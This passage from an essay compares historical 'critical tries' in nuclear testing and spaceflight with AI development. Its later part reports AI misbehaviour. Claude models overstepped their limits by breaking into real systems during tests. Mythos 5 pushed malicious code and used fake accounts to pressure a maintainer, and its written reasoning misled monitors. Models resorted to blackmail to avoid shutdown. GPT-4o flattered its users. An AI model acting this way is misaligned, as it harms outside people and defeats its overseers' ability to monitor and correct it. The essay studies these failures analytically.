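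In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced that number, since LA-602 contains no probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. But if Buck quoted Compton correctly, one official had privately decided how much risk to everyone on Earth was acceptable.

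Alex Zhao of OpenAI cited the episode in a comment on a recent petition about the pace of AI development. He wrote that the scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replies that the scientists had settled the question before the test. The correction is fair, although "settled" overstates what the scientists could have known without measurements.

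Ord criticises the procedure. Nobody outside the project checked the calculations, because of wartime secrecy, and the people who made them badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord would have had a second group analyse the problem independently and another look for the strongest reasons to stop. He also notes that restraint by the United States alone would not have removed the danger, since a German bomb could also have ignited the atmosphere. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control.

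### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos scientists got another important calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, they detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or six to seven, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The bomb yielded fifteen megatons, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

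The error concerned the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that lithium-7, about 60 per cent of the lithium, would do almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

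Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, contaminating islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September. Public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Bomb designers also learned from the mistake and made lithium-7 a standard ingredient.

Ord uses Bravo to question the ignition calculation. The scientists of 1954 knew more about fusion than the wartime scientists and had spent longer on their prediction, yet they overlooked an important reaction. He thinks anyone risking the whole world should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error, and Bravo makes it hard to believe that the wartime scientists had met that standard. LA-602 also omitted a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, though this did not affect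 its conclusion about ignition. Wiescher and Langanke note that tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

The two calculations differed in how much error they could tolerate. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so any large omission gave the wrong answer. LA-602 only had to show that the gains stayed below the losses, and it deliberately overestimated the gains. A mistake as large as Bravo's, a factor of two or three, would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference for a bomb with one hundred-millionth of the energy needed for ignition. A critical try is much less frightening when the conclusion would hold despite a large mistake. AI developers do not yet have a calculation like that for whether a system more capable than people would stay under control.

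### False alarms and a crisis

People have learned about the risk of nuclear war mainly from near misses. The worst was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering Soviet missiles there. During the crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two countries set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, usually called the hotline.

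The hotline would not have helped with another danger in the same crisis. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The incident could not have influenced the reforms of 1963, because the American public did not learn of it for decades.

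On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed data from an exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. NORAD then moved such testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 its displays showed missiles again. The system constantly tested its own connections by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had put false numbers in place of the zeros. Engineers changed the format and added automatic error checks.

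The Soviet system had a similar failure on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite network reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile flames, and engineers revised the software.

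After each of these failures, people corrected the fault they had found, and the next false alarm had a different cause. Similarly, reactor operators reduced familiar faults but remained exposed to rare combinations. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, though, somebody had time to compare the warning with other evidence or with common sense. This is some evidence that the wider system can tolerate false alarms, but weaker evidence that it could do so during a crisis, when officers would be expecting an attack.

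### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. People often estimate the annual risk from this record using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with a nuclear war and one without before calculating the proportion. The estimate is (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), or 1/83, about 1.2 per cent a year.

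The record is stronger evidence against very high risks than it is for the specific estimate from Laplace's rule. If the annual risk had been 3.6 per cent, the chance of 81 quiet years would have been only 5 per cent, so 3.6 per cent is the usual 95 per cent upper bound. The record gives no useful lower bound. A common alternative to Laplace's rule adds half a year of each kind instead of a whole year, which cuts the estimate to 0.6 per cent.

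Other researchers have used more than the number of years without a nuclear war. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He assumed that events capable of starting such a crisis happen in about 6 per cent of years and that a third of them do start one. He then gave each crisis a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave any such use a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled war between the United States and Russia caused by a false alarm, and their 90 per cent range for the risk was 0.02 to 7 per cent a year.

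The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked in 2024 how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among nuclear experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The table converts these answers to annual rates and shows how compatible each is with the record.

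| Estimate | Event | Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without the event at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any nuclear war | 1.2% | 37% |
| 95% upper bound | Any nuclear war | 3.6% | 5% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 98–67% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.02–7% | 98–0.3% |
| Nuclear experts | More than ten million deaths | 0.24% | 82% |
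| Superforecasters | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

Only the top of Barrett and colleagues' range fits the record badly. The other estimates differ by a factor of more than fifty, and another few decades of peace would do little to show which is right. Some of the difference comes from the events they cover, since a war could begin and end with one small weapon. Most of the rest depends on judgements about how leaders would behave, which nobody can test. The record would look almost the same whether the experts were right or had overestimated the risk fivefold.

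The calculations also assign every year the same risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, 1962 was far more dangerous than an average year, and next year's risk depends much more on whether a similar crisis occurs than on the average since 1945.

### Whether survival hides the danger

A clean record may also be misleading because nobody could look back on a disaster that had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the risk of such disasters when they judge it by past frequency. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no survivor could observe.

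In the simplest model that Ćirković and colleagues give, a catastrophe happens in some period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. People who exist afterwards will find the catastrophe in their past with probability *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. People who exist afterwards then have only a 1-in-11 chance of finding an eruption in their past, while the true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, nobody would ever find one in their past, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues say that people should then have no confidence in estimates based on history.

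The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than were likely. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and in his analysis the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is still a good guide to the true one.

Thomas illustrates this with Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who watches Earth from Mars, where no eruption could hurt her. Jill could have seen an eruption wipe out life on Earth. Since she has not, she can reasonably conclude that such eruptions are uncommon. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's past. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his view of volcanoes. Similarly, in an older example by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of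 fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have noticed anything if they had hit him.

Thomas acknowledges that his answer depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some theories give extra weight to possible worlds with more people in them, or fewer, which could change how Jack or Jill should interpret the record. His objection is persuasive for a case as simple as Jack's, because anyone defending a theory that made Jack and Jill disagree would have to explain what Jill had overlooked.

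The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it seems to. Ćirković and colleagues mention nuclear war as a possible existential risk, but their argument is mainly about natural disasters. In their formula, the bias disappears when *Q*, the chance that humanity survives the event, is 1, because there would always be survivors who knew that a war had happened. Suppose there had been a 50 per cent chance of a large nuclear war since 1945, and a 5 per cent chance that such a war would have killed everyone. People alive today would then have a 49 per cent chance of finding a war in their past, close to the true 50 per cent.

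The correction would be larger if it were based on each person's own chance of surviving. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. If everyone had a one-in-three chance of surviving, the same formula would make the true probability of war twice the historical estimate. Thomas would reject even that correction, which is small compared with the differences between the published estimates.

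The dispute matters much more for a disaster that would leave no survivors, such as the AI takeover that Yudkowsky fears. Suppose someone thought the annual risk of such a disaster was equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and then lived through 81 years without one. On Thomas's view, the probability that the risk is 5 per cent should fall from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent, while on the view that survival is no evidence about the risk, it should stay at 50 per cent.

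## Space missions that could not be repaired after launch

Spaceflight has produced many failures to study, whereas estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ widely partly because there have been no large nuclear wars to count. After launch, nobody can replace a spacecraft's bad valve, and engineers can usually correct only what they can reach by radio. Since 2010, almost half of new rocket types have failed on their first flight, while every Mars mission NASA launched from 2001 to 2020 succeeded. The difference depends on how much the people involved had been able to practise and how many spacecraft they had already lost.

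### Viking 1 and the update that silenced it

NASA's Viking 1 lander reached the surface of Mars on 20 July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still working six years later. Engineers could send it new software by radio. One of those updates ended the mission, as Mudgway (1983) describes in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*.

By January 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Engineers tried to restore them by discharging them deeply, but in one case 80 per cent of the gain disappeared within four months. That August, battery specialists recommended charging less often and discharging each battery to a set voltage rather than for a set time. A station in Australia sent the new instructions on 19 November. The lander did not transmit when it should have, and the next day the project declared an emergency.

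The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a safety switch. Within a week they realised that the battery instructions had overwritten the data used to point the lander's main antenna at Earth.

By then one of the lander's two receivers had failed and the other worked only through the main antenna, so engineers had no other way to reach the lander. In January 1982 they had added a program to make it transmit by itself after about eight weeks without a command, in case the second receiver failed too. The program could not help while the lander was aiming its signal away from Earth. The backup equipment at Fukushima had a similar shared weakness.

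The engineers used an old simulation program to work out where Viking's antenna would point if the computer read battery settings as directions. It would face Earth only by chance, on certain days. They sent commands at 80 kilowatts, eight times the power of a routine contact. NASA had retired the computers that sent Viking's commands automatically, so operators had to load the commands by hand, and three transmissions in early December were useless because somebody had left out a required string of bits. NASA stopped trying to make contact in March 1983.

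In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky writes that the error "had destroyed the intended mechanism for recovering from errors". He says that the antenna had been pointing at an orbiter, but NASA had switched that orbiter off in 1980. This mistake does not affect his argument. Engineers can use a radio link to correct many faults, but not a fault in the link itself. Similarly, if an AI's willingness to accept correction is flawed, its makers may be unable to correct that flaw.

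Viking 1 is also evidence that engineers can keep a spacecraft working from Earth. Before the update that ended the mission, they had used the same radio link to help keep the lander running for about 25 times as long as planned, despite a failed receiver and ageing batteries. The mission was a success by any reasonable standard.

### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, the spacecraft began to pressurise its propellant tanks, which involved opening valves with small explosive charges. Controllers had programmed it to switch off its transmitter first because the shock from the charges might damage the transmitter's tubes. They expected a signal again after fourteen minutes but never received one.

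The investigators had neither wreckage nor data from the moment of failure. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), they examined 59 possible explanations. They rejected any that could not have silenced the spacecraft within the fourteen minutes or kept it silent afterwards. They also rejected chance faults unrelated to the pressurisation, because these would have required a remarkable coincidence. The most probable remaining explanation had four steps.

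1. The main engines burned a fuel with an oxidiser, and the two chemicals ignite on contact. One-way valves were supposed to stop the oxidiser from leaking back into the pipes that would carry helium to both tanks.
2. During the eleven-month flight, a gram or two of oxidiser seeped past those valves and condensed in the cold pipes.
3. When the explosive valves opened, the helium swept some of the oxidiser into the pipe leading to the fuel tank, where it met fuel and ignited.
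4. The pipe burst. Escaping helium made the spacecraft spin too fast to communicate or to collect enough sunlight, and fuel sprayed over its electronics.

Laboratory tests supported the second step by showing that one to two grams of oxidiser could have leaked even through valves that were working normally. The investigators calculated that burning less than a tenth of a gram would release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the pipe. But when a laboratory mixed the chemicals in similar pipework, most trials produced no surge in pressure. The investigators could not rule out a faulty pressure regulator, a short circuit, or a piece of an explosive valve shooting out and hitting something. The spacecraft stopped transmitting almost three days before its engines were due to fire, although Yudkowsky says that the explosion came when the engine restarted.

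Mars Observer had begun as a modified weather satellite. Its one-way valves had a good record in Earth orbit, where the pipes stay warm and fresh gas regularly clears them, but nobody had shown that the valves would hold for eleven months in the cold. NASA's investigators called relying on such a record a "heritage trap", and it is another case of distribution shift. The smooth flight to Mars was equally poor evidence that the spacecraft would work, because it had not yet performed the step that probably destroyed it.

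Controllers had turned off the transmitter to protect it, but the investigators thought they should have left it on. With data from those minutes, engineers would very probably know what caused the loss, and a slower sequence might have let them catch the fault in time.

NASA still learned from the loss of Mars Observer. In 1996 it published a formal lesson for later designers, *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks*. Mars Global Surveyor, launched that year with copies of several of the lost instruments, worked at Mars for nine years. But the lesson about valves did not help with a different kind of mistake. Other Mars Observer instruments flew again on Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999 because of an error in converting units, according to The Planetary Society's *Every mission to Mars ever*.

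### Apollo 11's rehearsals

Carlsmith uses the first crewed Moon landing, on 20 July 1969, as an example of something complicated that people got right the first time. By then NASA had tried almost every part of the flight separately.

Between 1966 and 1968, five robotic Surveyor craft landed gently on the Moon and showed that the ground would bear a lander's weight. The Saturn V rocket flew twice without a crew. On the second flight, in April 1968, it vibrated severely, two engines stopped early and another failed to restart. Engineers found and corrected the causes, and the next Saturn V took the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. In March 1969 Apollo 9 tested the lunar module, the craft that would land, in orbit around Earth. Two months later Apollo 10's crew flew another lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back. The main things new to Apollo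 11 were the last part of the descent, the landing, the walk on the Moon and the take-off.

The rehearsals were dangerous. In January 1967 a fire during a practice countdown killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft. In May 1968 Neil Armstrong ejected from a training craft shortly before it crashed. The programme could recover from both failures.

One of the most useful rehearsals for the Apollo 11 moon landing took place earlier the same month. During a simulated descent, trainers made the computer issue an unfamiliar alarm, and flight controllers wrongly called off the landing. Engineers then wrote out what every such alarm meant. In the real descent, the computer gave several alarms of the same kind because a radar was overloading it with needless work. The software had been designed to drop less important tasks when the computer had too much to do. The simulators had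 not reproduced the radar fault, but the rehearsal had prepared the controllers to recognise the type of alarm, and they told the crew to continue.

Armstrong said decades later that he had expected about an even chance of landing on the Moon on Apollo 11 and a 90 per cent chance of getting home. If he was right, the success owed a good deal to luck as well as preparation. Launch records are a better guide to the odds than one famous success or two famous failures.

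### First flights and later flights

Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists the early flights of new orbital rockets from 2010 to March 2025. Its strict definition of failure includes the first Ariane 6 flight, which reached orbit but could not finish its mission. The last column of the table, calculated from the same list, covers only the twelve rockets that had flown at least five times.

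| Flight | Failures among all new rockets | Failure rate | Failures among the 12 rockets with five flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% | 4 |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% | 1 |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% | 2 |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0 |

The third column exaggerates how much rocket makers learn, because some companies gave up after early failures and dropped out of the later rows. The last column avoids this by following the same rockets throughout. These rockets failed on 4 of their 12 first flights and 3 of their next 48, so the failure rate fell from 33 to 6 per cent. The drop probably reflects real learning, though the sample is small and leaves out every design that its maker abandoned early.

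The failure rate of first flights has hardly changed since the beginning of the space age. In 2006 The Space Review counted the first launches of 48 rocket families, going back to Sputnik, and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44 per cent. A later article there reasonably argued that the earliest rockets should not count against modern ones, since hardly anyone in the 1950s knew how to build a rocket, but the rockets in Slingshot's list did no better. People knew far more about rockets by 2010, but many of the organisations building them were new.

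Experienced builders have done better. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted the first two flights of new American rockets from 1980 to 2017 by builders with at least five successful launches behind them. Fifteen of the 151 flights (10 per cent) failed to complete their mission. Part of the gap arises because they counted a rocket as new even if only its engine or upper stage had changed. Experience does not guarantee a successful first flight. All five new Long March rockets in Slingshot's list succeeded first time, but Europe's Ariane 6 and Japan's H3 did not.

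Cross and Vesely, who worked for NASA, wanted better forecasts because standard risk calculations had been too optimistic about early flights. Those calculations describe a mature rocket whose worst faults engineers have already removed. For a hypothetical new rocket, Cross and Vesely put the risk at 1 in 7 on the first flight, falling to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. Assuming that several of its parts were already proven on other rockets cut the first-flight risk from 13 to 9 per cent. They warned that new technologies might fail in ways nobody had seen before, which an adjustment for proven parts would not cover.

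### The record at Mars

Mars missions are a harder test because a spacecraft has to survive launch and months of flight before its most difficult manoeuvres. The Soviet Union's first nine attempts failed, according to The Space Report's *Mars Missions*. By 2016, fewer than half of the 42 missions launched by all countries had reached their objective and returned significant data, according to Astronomy's *Mars missions* (2016).

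The next table covers NASA's Mars launches through 2020, as listed by the Planetary Society. Each launch counts once, however many craft it carried, and is a success if the spacecraft reached Mars and carried out its main task.

| Launch years | NASA launches | Successes | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1969 | 4 | 3 | Mariner 3 |
| 1971–1975 | 4 | 3 | Mariner 8 |
| 1992–1999 | 5 | 2 | Mars Observer, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander |
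| 2001–2020 | 9 | 9 | None |

NASA succeeded with 8 of its first 13 launches and later with nine in a row. At its earlier success rate, it would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of nine straight successes, so it almost certainly improved. But nine successes are too few to show that the risk is now small. Even with a 28 per cent risk of failure on each launch, NASA would have had a 5 per cent chance of such a run.

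The improvement was not steady either. NASA's worst period came after it had sent nothing to Mars for seventeen years. Budgets may also have mattered, since NASA flew Mars Climate Orbiter under a philosophy it called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", according to its second report on the spacecraft's loss. An organisation can lose some of what it has learned if experienced people leave or managers stop paying for checks.

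### How far the comparison fits AI

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a worse position than spacecraft builders. The builders of Mars Observer knew the relevant laws of physics and had years to prepare for one specific mission, yet they lost the spacecraft. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what happens inside a large AI model. He compares AI developers with medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would.

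NASA's investigators concluded that JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, did not understand the spacecraft as deeply as they had expected. A backup clock would not have taken over properly if the main one had failed, and nobody discovered this until after the loss. Nobody had tested the assembled pressurisation system for dirt. The investigators could not connect most of these weaknesses to the failure, but the mission was not a clear example of excellent engineers failing only because the task was new. This offers little reassurance about AI, whose developers understand their systems less well and can also cut corners.

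Yudkowsky also points out that competent engineers refuse hopeless projects. A nuclear engineer would not agree to build a reactor that used only plain water to absorb neutrons, and a rocket engineer would not promise to make a safe virus that stopped people ageing. Spaceflight's success rates therefore come from projects that knowledgeable people had already judged feasible. If nobody can yet make that judgement about aligning a superintelligence, even the success rate of first flights may overstate the chance of succeeding.

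That record may be too pessimistic. Companies often launch a new rocket early because they can afford to lose it. When Isar Aerospace's Spectrum fell into the sea in 2025 after about 30 seconds of flight, the company's chief executive said the launch had "met all our expectations". People usually prepare for longer when a failure would be unacceptable. NASA put two astronauts on the Space Shuttle's first launch, in 1981, and they returned safely. The Shuttle's first fatal accident came on its 25th flight, so the successful first flight had not shown that the design was safe.

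AI developers can also test in ways that spacecraft builders cannot. They can run exact copies of a model thousands of times, change it and run it again before releasing it widely. Mars Observer's builders had no practical way to put the whole spacecraft through eleven months of cold, weightless flight, then improve it and repeat the test. If the important faults appear in ordinary use, AI developers should find far more of them before the first critical try than NASA could before a launch.

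A valve leaks at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it. Apollo's engineers could approach the Moon in stages because they had no reason to expect the lunar module to behave differently in the last 15 kilometres. An AI, however, might behave well only because it recognises a test, and running the same test thousands more times would not reveal this.

NASA's best results also came after it had failed and been able to try again. If the first failure of an advanced AI would be final, its developers would be more like a team making a first flight than like NASA after 2000. Failure rates for first and early flights range from about 10 per cent for experienced American builders to 45 per cent for all builders. Neither rate applies directly to AI, but even the lower one is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton reportedly set for the Trinity test.

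## What trial and error has corrected in AI systems so far

AI developers have released, corrected and re-released many models, none powerful enough for a failure to be final. In 2025 and 2026, this worked better for some faults than for others. OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering model within days. Anthropic found training that nearly eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour in tests of its Claude models, but a later Claude model failed badly in a different situation. Testers are also finding it harder to tell whether a better test result means a better model.

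### A correction within five days

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

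All five conditions for learning held reasonably well. The fault was obvious to users, and OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed. It also controlled the servers that ran the model, so it could replace the faulty version for everyone at once, which no maker of steam boilers could have done. A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves loses this ability.

The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

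OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped cause the model's flattery, so it was a poor way to detect the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' ratings over the experts' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since added a test for flattery and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the ratings are good.

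### Failures that took months to find

Some failures in 2026 were much harder to notice. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real computer systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up, which another company had built, left them online.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of tests. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to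 review, and the review found no further cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The longest lag was therefore about seven months. That is short compared with the twenty-five years it took to establish the harm from DDT, but an AI company can release several models in seven months. The searches also show that AI developers have an advantage over most earlier industries, because they can keep a record of nearly everything a model does and search it again when they learn what to look for.

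The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed a similar failure sooner. On 28 July 2026 its security team detected unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had been testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never did, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

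Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In some challenges, the testers' instructions had mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to a solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs of these challenges, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

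Developers also look for failures by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to directly monitor what happens inside a model.

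A model's written reasoning can mislead whoever checks it. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Anthropic's own monitoring system would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### What the replays of the Mythos 5 incident found

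Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. An AI model on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it does not run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

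After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it keep working, it continued the attack in every sample, even after sixteen edits. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for treating the maintainer as real. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the training put too much weight on completing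 tasks.

They could not confirm that suspicion because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. AISI worked closely with Anthropic, as crash investigators can with an aircraft's manufacturer, but the evidence about the training remained indirect. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also due to review the incident.

Mythos 5's correct answers show that it could recognise the harm, but its actions did not match them. Asking an AI questions may therefore give testers little indication of what it will do during a long, difficult task.

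### Whether the lessons carried over

Anthropic learned a good deal from a failure its researchers found in 2025, when they put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models including Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried several remedies.

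The researchers considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, bad behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities, or the safety training might have had gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the dilemmas asked the model to act by itself, using tools such as email. In situations the training had not covered, the model seemed to fall back on patterns in the text it had first learned from, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

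The most obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers compared this with other kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
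|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. Those conversations were quite unlike the test, because a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text written to resemble the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

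The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. They consider this approach risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem. Anthropic had used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the better methods.

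In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later training. The stories were not about blackmail, so developers can evidently teach some lessons that apply beyond the examples they use.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more evidence that lessons carry over. AI agents devised training to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each. Automating this research could greatly speed up correction, but only for faults that somebody has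 already identified and can measure.

By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it had released since Opus 4.5. If it also used them on Mythos 5, they did not prevent the incident two months later. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered a limited set of situations and that the methods might work less well on more capable models. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The record fits the view that lessons carry over to similar situations, sometimes surprisingly well, but may fail when models begin a new kind of work.

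### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Models released after Mythos 5 did much better in AISI's tests. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The next table combines those results with results from the replays of the original incident.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the new challenges | Main reason given for stopping | Continued the attack in replays |
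|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Consistently |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task | Left out |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Frequently |
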